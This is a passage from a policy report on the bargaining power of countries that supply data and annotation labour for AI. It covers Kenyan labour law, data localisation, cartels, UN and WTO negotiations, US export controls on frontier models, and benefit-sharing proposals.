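None of these laws sets a wage or working hours specifically for data work. The clothing industry has a stronger model. After the Rana Plaza factory complex in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, brands and unions signed a legally binding agreement on factory safety. The brands had to help pay for repairs and keep buying from the larger factories for at least two years. GIZ finds no equivalent in AI, where the main schemes, such as certification by the employer-rating project Fairwork, are voluntary. Governments have negotiated a convention on platform work at the International Labour Organization, but it would bind states, not AI developers.

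### Do stricter rules cost jobs?

Kenya's Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, defended the business bill as a way to make the country more attractive to investors, according to Kenyans.co.ke. There are jobs at stake. The consultancy Genesis estimated that outsourcing employed about 35,000 Kenyans in 2025 and could employ 100,000 within three or four years with the right government support, as The Star's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025) reports. If each of the 65,000 new workers gained as much as a Sama employee in the trial, the benefit would be

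65,000 × $95 × 12 = $74 million a year

That forecast doesn't show how many of the jobs depend on protecting Meta from lawsuits. Cheaper electricity or better internet might bring more of those jobs.

Lawsuits can make a location more expensive. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 moderators in Nairobi for five years, at 2,000 hours each a year. An award of $28 million, the amount the 30 former moderators want, would add $2.80 to the cost of each of those 10 million hours. Even a 10% chance of paying it would add an expected 28 cents an hour, enough to make the developer leave in the earlier example. But leaving doesn't cancel claims for past harm. The developer could also reduce its risk by paying for counselling and limiting exposure to violent material. People who label street photographs are much less likely to bring such claims.

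The best evidence for the companies' argument is that Meta's moderation work moved to Ghana after the Kenyan moderators organised. But Meta may have had other reasons to choose Ghana, and Sajjad reports that it faces legal action over working conditions there too. Meta cancelled its annotation contract with Sama in 2026 after press reports about its smart glasses, not after a new Kenyan tax or labour law.

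Other industries provide better evidence on how rules affect employment. In the 1990s, activists campaigned against low pay in Indonesian factories that made clothes and shoes for foreign brands. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse found that wages rose considerably in the factories they targeted, with no significant fall in employment. Profits fell, though, and small factories became more likely to close. Bangladesh's clothing exports grew from about $21 billion in the year before the safety agreement to $34 billion six years later. The agreement clearly didn't destroy the industry, though exports might have grown faster without it. These results may not carry over to data work, because moving a clothing factory is much harder than sending photographs to a different office.

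Threats to leave are weaker when a company needs people in a particular place. Uber can't use drivers in Accra to serve passengers in Nairobi. When Kenya proposed a cap on ride-hailing commissions, the companies lobbied to weaken it, but organised drivers helped keep their success partial, according to SOMO's *Kenya*. In 2025 Meta warned that penalties in Nigeria might force it to withdraw Facebook and Instagram. Both were still available there in September 2026, when a Lagos judge ruled that Meta's contract with its users was not a legal basis for profiling them for advertisements and ordered it to pay $100,000 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). An advertiser that wants to reach Nigerians needs Nigerian users, so a government risks less by regulating data collected from residents than by taxing annotation.

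Stricter rules may even attract data work. In November 2026 Kenya and the European Union concluded talks on an arrangement that would let personal data move freely between them, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026). The EU grants such arrangements only to countries whose privacy protection it considers adequate. If the deal takes effect, a French hospital could send scans to annotators in Nairobi with less legal work, and that saving might be worth more to its supplier than 20 cents an hour.

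### Kenya's health records

In December 2025 Kenya signed a five-year health agreement and a separate data-sharing agreement with the United States. The Citizen's *Court declares US-Kenya health deal unconstitutional* (2026) calls the health agreement the first such deal since President Donald Trump dismantled the American aid agency USAID. The United States promised $1.6 billion. The $2.5 billion in the headline of ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) also includes extra spending that Kenya promised.

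The American money comes to $320 million a year, or about $6 per resident. It was meant to support health care, including treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, not to pay for the records. But negotiating over aid and data together weakens the seller, because a ministry that needs medicine for HIV patients may have to sign a bad offer that it could refuse if it were only selling data and could wait for another.

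The Consumer Federation of Kenya and Senator Okiya Omtatah challenged the U.S. health funding agreement in court. They objected to the lack of public participation and feared that American drug laboratories would use Kenyans' data. The federation also argued that Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall the data or control its use once it was abroad, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026). If so, Kenya would lose bargaining power once it handed over the data, the reverse of Vernon's bargain, in which the host country gains power once a foreign company has invested.

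The courts changed course twice:

1. On 19 December 2025 the High Court suspended the agreement while it considered the case.
2. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal lifted the suspension. It found that interrupting treatment could cost patients their lives, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).
3. On 8 December 2026 the High Court declared both the health agreement and the data-sharing agreement unconstitutional.

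The final ruling rested on Article 10 of the constitution, which requires public participation, among other principles. KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), a statement by a Kenyan health-rights group, says the fault lay in the process behind the two agreements. Kenya could therefore sign similar terms after consulting the public. A higher court could also reverse the decision. Any records that Kenya sent abroad while the agreement was in force can't be retrieved through the ruling.

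The dispute shows that courts can restrain a government that makes a data deal without consulting its citizens. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the objections mainly concerned privacy and drug research. The court also did not say what Kenya should charge for its records.

### Royalties and local storage

In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's industry ministry recommended a compulsory licence for training AI on copyrighted work. Developers could train models on any work they had obtained lawfully, and owners could not refuse or negotiate individually. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute the money to writers, musicians, publishers and other owners. A government-appointed panel would set the rate.

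Owners could not sell separately, so they could not undercut each other the way the sellers of similar datasets did in the earlier example. The royalty would depend on the developer's sales, so it could bring in money even after the developer had copied the works. India can make such a demand because developers want its hundreds of millions of internet users. Madagascar could pass the same law, but a developer might give up the Malagasy market rather than pay.

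The industry association Nasscom dissented from the proposal, preferring a broad exception that would let developers train on such material without paying. The amount owners would receive is also uncertain. At a rate of 1%, a developer with $1 billion in relevant revenue would pay $10 million, or $10 each if a million owners shared it equally. Annotators would receive nothing, because they don't own the copyright in their labels.

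Data-localisation rules require companies to store or process some data inside the country. India's central bank has required payment companies to store data on Indian payments only in India since 2018. It barred Mastercard from adding new Indian customers in 2021 and lifted the ban a year later, when Mastercard complied. India, a large market, got the local storage it asked for, but this did not give it a share of Mastercard's profits.

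Kenya's rules are looser. Regulations from 2021 cover data on subjects such as health care, education and civil registration, but an organisation can comply by keeping one copy in Kenya. This makes it easier for a Kenyan regulator to inspect the records, and a developer can still use another copy abroad. Kenya's AI strategy for 2025–2030 favours local processing, and Sajjad warns that such policies could grow into "data embargoes" against American companies. However, the strategy is not law, and the planned arrangement with the EU points towards freer movement of data.

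Storage rules can also hurt local companies. If servers in Nairobi cost more than servers abroad, a Kenyan start-up must pay the difference, while a large foreign developer may hardly notice it. Kenya's parliament has been cautious about AI regulation for similar reasons. In October 2026 a Senate committee rejected the country's first AI bill because its penalties and compliance rules might discourage local innovation, according to *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026).

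### Could suppliers form a cartel?

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is the most obvious example of suppliers acting together. Its members produced about half of the world's oil in 1973, when prices roughly quadrupled within months. Drivers and power stations couldn't quickly switch to another fuel. But high prices encouraged production in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico, and OPEC's share fell below a third by 1985. Saudi Arabia cut its output by more than half to support the price while other members exceeded their quotas. The price collapsed when Saudi Arabia stopped holding back its output.

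Data and data work are poorly suited to a cartel. A cartel needs to control most of the supply, prevent its members from cheating and hold back sales without ruining itself. Its buyers must also have few substitutes.

| Condition | Oil in 1973 | Simple annotation | Data already online | Unreleased health records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few sellers control most of the supply | Yes | No | No, developers already have copies | Each government controls its own |
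| Buyers lack substitutes | Yes, for several years | No | Usually not | Sometimes, for rare diseases or populations |
| Members can detect secret sales | Often, by tracking tankers | With difficulty | No | With difficulty, since the seller keeps the original |
| Sellers can wait | Yes, oil keeps underground | No, an unworked hour is lost | No, it is too late | For a while, until the records go out of date |

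Copper is a closer parallel for data that developers have already copied. Chile, Peru, Zambia and Zaire formed a copper exporters' group in 1967. In the mid-1970s they agreed to cut exports, but prices stayed low. Other countries kept mining, and factories could melt down scrap from old wires and pipes. Developers' existing datasets are like scrap that never runs out, because developers can reuse them for every new model.

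Export bans can succeed when one country dominates production. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines more than two thirds of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. The price of cobalt more than doubled that year. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020 to make companies process it locally. Chinese companies built smelters there, partly because the ore is mostly waste rock and expensive to ship. Indonesia's exports of processed nickel rose to many times the value of its former ore exports, but foreign owners receive much of the profit.

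Data weigh nothing, so a ban on exporting them doesn't give a developer the same reason to build its engineering office nearby. The developer could comply by renting a few servers in Nairobi and employing a handful of technicians. No supplier country has a share of the world's data comparable to Congo's share of cobalt.

A health ministry with rare records could get closer to the position of a mine owner by never selling copies of them. It could keep the records on its own computers, let developers send their training programs there, and charge for each use. Developers would have to come back to train another model, so the ministry could renegotiate the price. The ministry still wouldn't have complete control, because a developer would keep each trained model, with what it had learned from the records, and could go on selling it without returning. The ministry would also need expensive computers,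 and staff skilled enough to check that no patient's records had left with the model.

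## Negotiations between governments over AI rules and benefits

Countries that supply data and labour for AI have used votes, summits and trade talks to seek a say in its rules and a share of its gains. Kenya and the Philippines, for example, can't set the price of data labelling, but each has the same vote in the United Nations (UN) General Assembly as the United States. The main AI agreements neither set terms for data work nor give suppliers anything in return for it, which suggests that supplying data and labour has brought these countries little influence. Developing countries have won some concessions, but mostly because of their numbers or the size of their markets.

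### The UN panel and Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other groups. Developing countries had wanted a forum open to every state because a few rich countries had dominated earlier talks. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, El Salvador's co-chair describes many states as "eager to finally have a say".

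In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The United States, the leading AI power, could not stop the panel, but it does not have to act on its findings. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policies, and the Dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs instead of a negotiated agreement.

None of the Dialogue's seven official themes mentions data work. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), a group of civil society organisations, had asked governments to discuss "labour exploitation in data work". After the meeting, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* still called for governments to treat AI's effects on labour as a core issue.

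The co-chairs' summary does mention data, but as something countries lack. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists it with computing power and skills among the "persistent divides" between countries. A country can lack usable data of its own even while its workers label other people's photographs. Its shortage is an argument for aid, but the case for paying it would rest on the data it has supplied.

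### The summit in New Delhi

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first of the global AI summits to be held in a developing country. During the summit, the South Centre, a research organisation owned by developing countries, published a paper by Danish (2026) in *AI and the Global South*. The paper warned that developing countries could be "locked into a dependent role" as sources of data and cheap labour, and urged them to take the lead in international talks on AI.

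India asked mainly for wider access to computing power, models and training. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that supports those aims through voluntary measures but sets no terms for data work. Several AI companies separately promised to test their models in more languages and to publish aggregated usage figures. More testing could create work for annotators who speak Hindi or Tamil, but the companies did not promise them any rights over the results.

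India's main strength is the size of its market, as with its proposed copyright royalties. Its influence is hard to attribute to its data workers, because Madagascar also supplies data work, and arguably depends on it more, but had no comparable role at the summit.

### African Union, BRICS and G20 positions

The African Union adopted an AI strategy for its 55 member states in July 2024. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence followed in 2025 and announced a $60 billion fund for infrastructure, training and AI companies. African governments wrote both texts themselves, so adopting them was easier than raising the money will be. The fund is nearly three times Kenya's annual tax revenue, and most of it would have to come from investors and donors. The declaration focuses on building an African AI industry and offers little to people who annotate data for foreign companies.

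In a July 2025 statement on AI, BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and Egypt, called for the UN to lead on AI governance, for respect for each country's digital sovereignty, and for fair access to technology. The statement discusses workers in general terms but sets no standards for data annotation. Members would find it hard to agree on such standards, because China has leading AI developers that buy annotation, while Egypt and India have many workers who sell it.

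The most explicit mention of data labelling is in a text by groups that can't make rules. T20 South Africa's *T20 L20 Outcomes Statement* (2025), from the think tanks and trade unions that advised South Africa's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, demanded an end to exploitation in "AI data labelling and content regulation factories". G20 leaders did not adopt the demand in their declaration that November. The International Labour Organization's convention on platform work comes closer to what annotators need, but it also covers drivers and couriers, and it deals with working conditions rather than the ownership of AI.

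### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

Developing countries have had more success in blocking a rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Since 1998 its members had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. India, South Africa and Indonesia complained that this ban cost them revenue and made it harder to protect local companies. The United States wanted to make the ban permanent.

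In 2024 ministers extended the ban until their next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. At that conference, held in Cameroon in March 2026, they failed to agree on another extension, largely because the United States wanted a longer one than Brazil would accept. The WTO decides by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Data work had nothing to do with the outcome, and the ban's wording doesn't mention it.

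Supplier countries could even lose from such duties, because labels also cross borders electronically. In the earlier example, 1.5 million Kenyans spent $360 million a year on AI subscriptions. A 10% duty would raise

$360 million × 0.10 = $36 million

if they spent as much as before. But 100,000 Kenyan annotators could produce exports worth about $720 million, and a 10% duty in the countries that buy their labels would cost $72 million. WTO members also disagree about whether the ban covered the content of a transmission or only the act of sending it. It did not prevent countries from charging value-added tax.

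Indonesia's experience shows that a veto may be worth little to a country that needs access to a large market. In 2018 Indonesia created customs categories for software, with a duty of zero. In July 2025 it promised the United States to remove those categories and support a permanent ban on such duties. In the same deal, the United States cut its threatened tariff on Indonesian goods from 32% to 19%.

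The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the late 1990s, when countries negotiated rules on genetically modified organisms. Those with closer ties to the European Union tended to ratify the resulting protocol early, while those closer to the United States ratified it late or not at all.

### Sources of leverage

| Source of leverage | What it has achieved | Main weakness |
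|---|---|---|
| Data and labour | No clear influence over AI rules | Buyers can usually go elsewhere |
| Minerals | Higher cobalt prices for Congo; nickel smelters for Indonesia; concessions on technology for China | Most poor countries export ore without processing it |
| Energy and sites for data centres | Access to advanced chips for Gulf states | Countries compete by offering tax breaks |
| Large user markets | A leading role for India | Small or poor markets are easy to leave |
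| Votes in international bodies | The UN panel; no renewal of the WTO ban | Votes can't make a developer share anything |
| Coalitions | UN talks on taxing cross-border services | Members want different things |

Minerals have given countries more leverage than data has, but mainly when a country also processes them. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After China announced strict export controls in October 2025, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended US technology restrictions to many Chinese subsidiaries, and China suspended several of its controls in return. The World Bank notes that most developing countries have no such processing industry.

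Having large amounts of data seldom helps a government bargain. The data may be scattered across many agencies and languages, some of them too small to attract a developer.

A supplier country may not control the finished data. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that the US government could use existing law to stop American companies from selling training data to Chinese AI developers. If it did, an American vendor might be unable to sell labels made in Nairobi to a Chinese customer, even if Kenya's government had no objection.

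Data centres are more like the copper mines in Vernon's obsolescing bargain, because a company can't move one after building it. In November 2025 the United States allowed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy up to about 35,000 advanced chips each. Both countries had cheap energy, money to invest and close ties to Washington. Many other governments give away much of their bargaining power before construction starts. India has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, according to the World Bank, while Uzbekistan has offered tax exemptions and cheap electricity. The chips inside a data centre also go out of date within a few years, so the owner can threaten not to replace them.

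Coalitions are most useful when a developer can meet one rule for several countries at once. Suppose developers keep 20% of the $360 million that Kenyans spend as profit, or $72 million a year. If Kenya introduced an inspection that cost them $100 million a year, they would do better to leave. If two neighbours with markets of the same size accepted the same inspection, the profit at stake would be

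3 × $72 million = $216 million

and the developers would do better to stay.

African countries have already led a successful coalition on tax. In November 2023 a General Assembly committee voted 125 to 48 for their proposal to negotiate a UN tax convention, although most rich countries opposed it. One of the convention's first protocols is to cover income from services sold across borders, which could include AI subscriptions. The United States left the talks in February 2025, so a finished treaty might not bind the country where most leading AI developers are based.

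### Inspecting or refusing a foreign system

Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants to know whether a foreign AI model gives safe advice in Swahili. If the model runs on the developer's computers abroad, the ministry can only send it questions and read the answers. It can't examine the model's internal numbers, see what data the developer used or confirm that the model hasn't changed since the test.

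If the developer provides a copy, the ministry needs computers that can run it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each would have to share it:

1,000 / 80 = 12.5, so at least 13 chips

The equipment would cost several hundred thousand dollars, which Kenya could afford. It would take much more computing power to retrain the model to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that don't appear in ordinary answers.

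Refusing the model would be harder than inspecting it. If the ministry had already built its clinics' software around the model, it would have to find another foreign supplier or do without. The developer would know this, so a threat to refuse the model would give the ministry little leverage unless it had a working alternative.

Computing power is only part of the problem. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in the past decade. Amnesty International tried to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana but was refused access, which more computing power would not have changed. Kenya belongs to an international network of AI safety institutes, but these institutes mainly study the most advanced models rather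 than systems that governments already use.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the underlying problem is that nobody has to pay for audits. Brazil's AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, but less than 0.5% of that, about $21 million, is for oversight. They want development funders to require independent audits. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and could benefit, but their account of refused access and unpublished reports supports the argument.

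### The 2026 controls on leading models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The government feared that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws.

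The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, so helping to build a model gave people no right to use it. Annotators in Nairobi would have had no better claim. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and it isn't clear that using one over the internet counts as an export.

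The department lifted the controls less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). By then OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

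*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), also in Lawfare, reported in October that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing new models. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A Kenyan hospital that relies on an American model therefore can't look up the conditions under which it might lose access.

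The June order did limited damage, since customers could still use older models and other companies' models. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that American control is strongest while an American company hosts the model, and that broad or unpredictable restrictions could push other countries towards China or towards building their own models. No government can switch off an open model that a Kenyan company has already downloaded. But the World Bank finds that the open share of notable new models has fallen since 2020, and a company still needs a data centre to run one for many users.

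### Sharing the gains

Benefit sharing means any arrangement that passes AI income, access or capability to countries that don't own the leading systems. The main proposals differ in who would pay and who would be in charge.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would decide | Effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges to share exceptional profits | AI developers that sign | The developers, or a fund they set up | Little change, though recipients may come to rely on the fund |
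| Taxes on AI services | Developers or their customers | The government where people use the service | Little change, but the government controls the money |
| Shared computing capacity | Donors, development banks and member governments | The funders or a joint board | Less reliance on foreign cloud companies, but more on chip suppliers |
| Subsidised access | Developers and charities | The developers and charities | More reliance on one developer unless users can switch |

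The best-known pledge is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A developer would promise in advance to give away part of any profits that were very large compared with the world economy. In their example, it would give nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, and higher shares beyond that. World output is about $120 trillion, so a company that made $300 billion in a year would give

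0.01 × ($300 billion − $120 billion) = $1.8 billion

If everyone in the world received an equal share, each person would get about 22 cents, and Kenyans would get about $12 million in total. The sums would become large only if one company earned more than 1% of world output.

No leading developer has signed the clause. OpenAI once capped its investors' profits and assigned the rest to its non-profit parent, but dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The parent kept a stake of about 26%. Neither the cap nor the stake gave supplier countries a legal claim to the money.

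Governments can claim a share of foreign AI companies' revenue by taxing it. Kenya already taxes many foreign digital companies at about 3% of their revenue in the country, which would come to nearly $11 million on $360 million of AI subscriptions. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose could raise more, but the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies. India scrapped a 6% levy on online advertising in 2025 during trade talks with Washington. A tax on foreign AI also gives the government a small reason to want people to keep using it.

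Shared computing capacity could help countries that have none. At the New Delhi summit, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. If each chip and its share of the other equipment cost $40,000, the fund would buy 75,000 chips. Divided equally among 130 countries, that would be fewer than 600 each, while a leading developer may have more than 100,000 in one data centre. A few regional centres would be more useful, but the countries sharing them would have to agree on who could use them. American companies design most of the chips, so the US government could still block a delivery.

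Subsidised access is the quickest kind of benefit sharing to arrange, because it doesn't need a treaty. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that combines grants, credits for Anthropic's Claude models and technical help for health, education and other purposes. The 1.5 million Kenyan subscribers in the earlier example would spend that much in less than seven months. A clinic may still benefit greatly from a tool it couldn't otherwise afford.

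Anthropic and the foundation decide which projects to support, and a supplier country has no more right to the credits than any other poor country. The US export-control order came less than a month after the announcement, and free credits could not have kept Fable available. Projects would be less exposed to such orders if they kept their own records and tests in a form that works with several models.

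### The case for and against AI sovereignty

Governments use the term "AI sovereignty" for control over the data, computers and models on which their AI depends. African Business argues that African governments should use this control to gain bargaining power, since full independence is unrealistic for now. A country can reject a bad offer if it has a usable alternative, even an inferior one.

Suppose a foreign model would be worth $10 million a year to Kenya's health ministry. Without an alternative, the ministry might pay almost that much. If it could run an open model worth $7 million a year at a cost of $2 million, it would gain $5 million without the foreign developer. The most it should then pay for the foreign model is

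$10 million − ($7 million − $2 million) = $5 million

The alternative could therefore save the ministry up to $5 million a year without ever being used. But if the ministry had to build a $40 million data centre that lasted five years, the cost would be $8 million a year, more than the saving. Two ministries of the same size could share the data centre and save up to $10 million a year between them.

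The World Bank warns that pursuing AI sovereignty can become a "development trap". A local data centre still needs foreign chips and software, and the cloud provider may have to obey its home country's laws. Countries that build separately also give up some of the savings from a larger market, which makes the next project more expensive. Their governments may face protests like those over new data centres in Johor, Malaysia, while having less to spend on schools and clinics. Danish cites a forecast of about $1.3 trillion in worldwide spending on sovereign AI by 2030, yet only 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet.

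Foreign companies can also profit from governments' wish for independence. African Business reports that the Chinese company Huawei has expanded its cloud and data-centre business in Africa by promising sovereign capacity. A government that buys from Huawei to avoid Amazon may get a better price but still depends on a foreign supplier.

Both arguments favour spending on whatever makes it easier to switch suppliers. The World Bank recommends using several suppliers, open models and coalitions rather than building everything at home. The Global Digital Justice Forum calls open models and open data "necessary, but not sufficient" in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a civil society submission to the UN, and also asks for public funding and local control over data. For Kenya's health ministry, a good first purchase might be a private set of medical questions in Swahili, with answers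 checked by Kenyan doctors. The ministry could use it to compare every model foreign companies offered it, and it would cost far less than a data centre.
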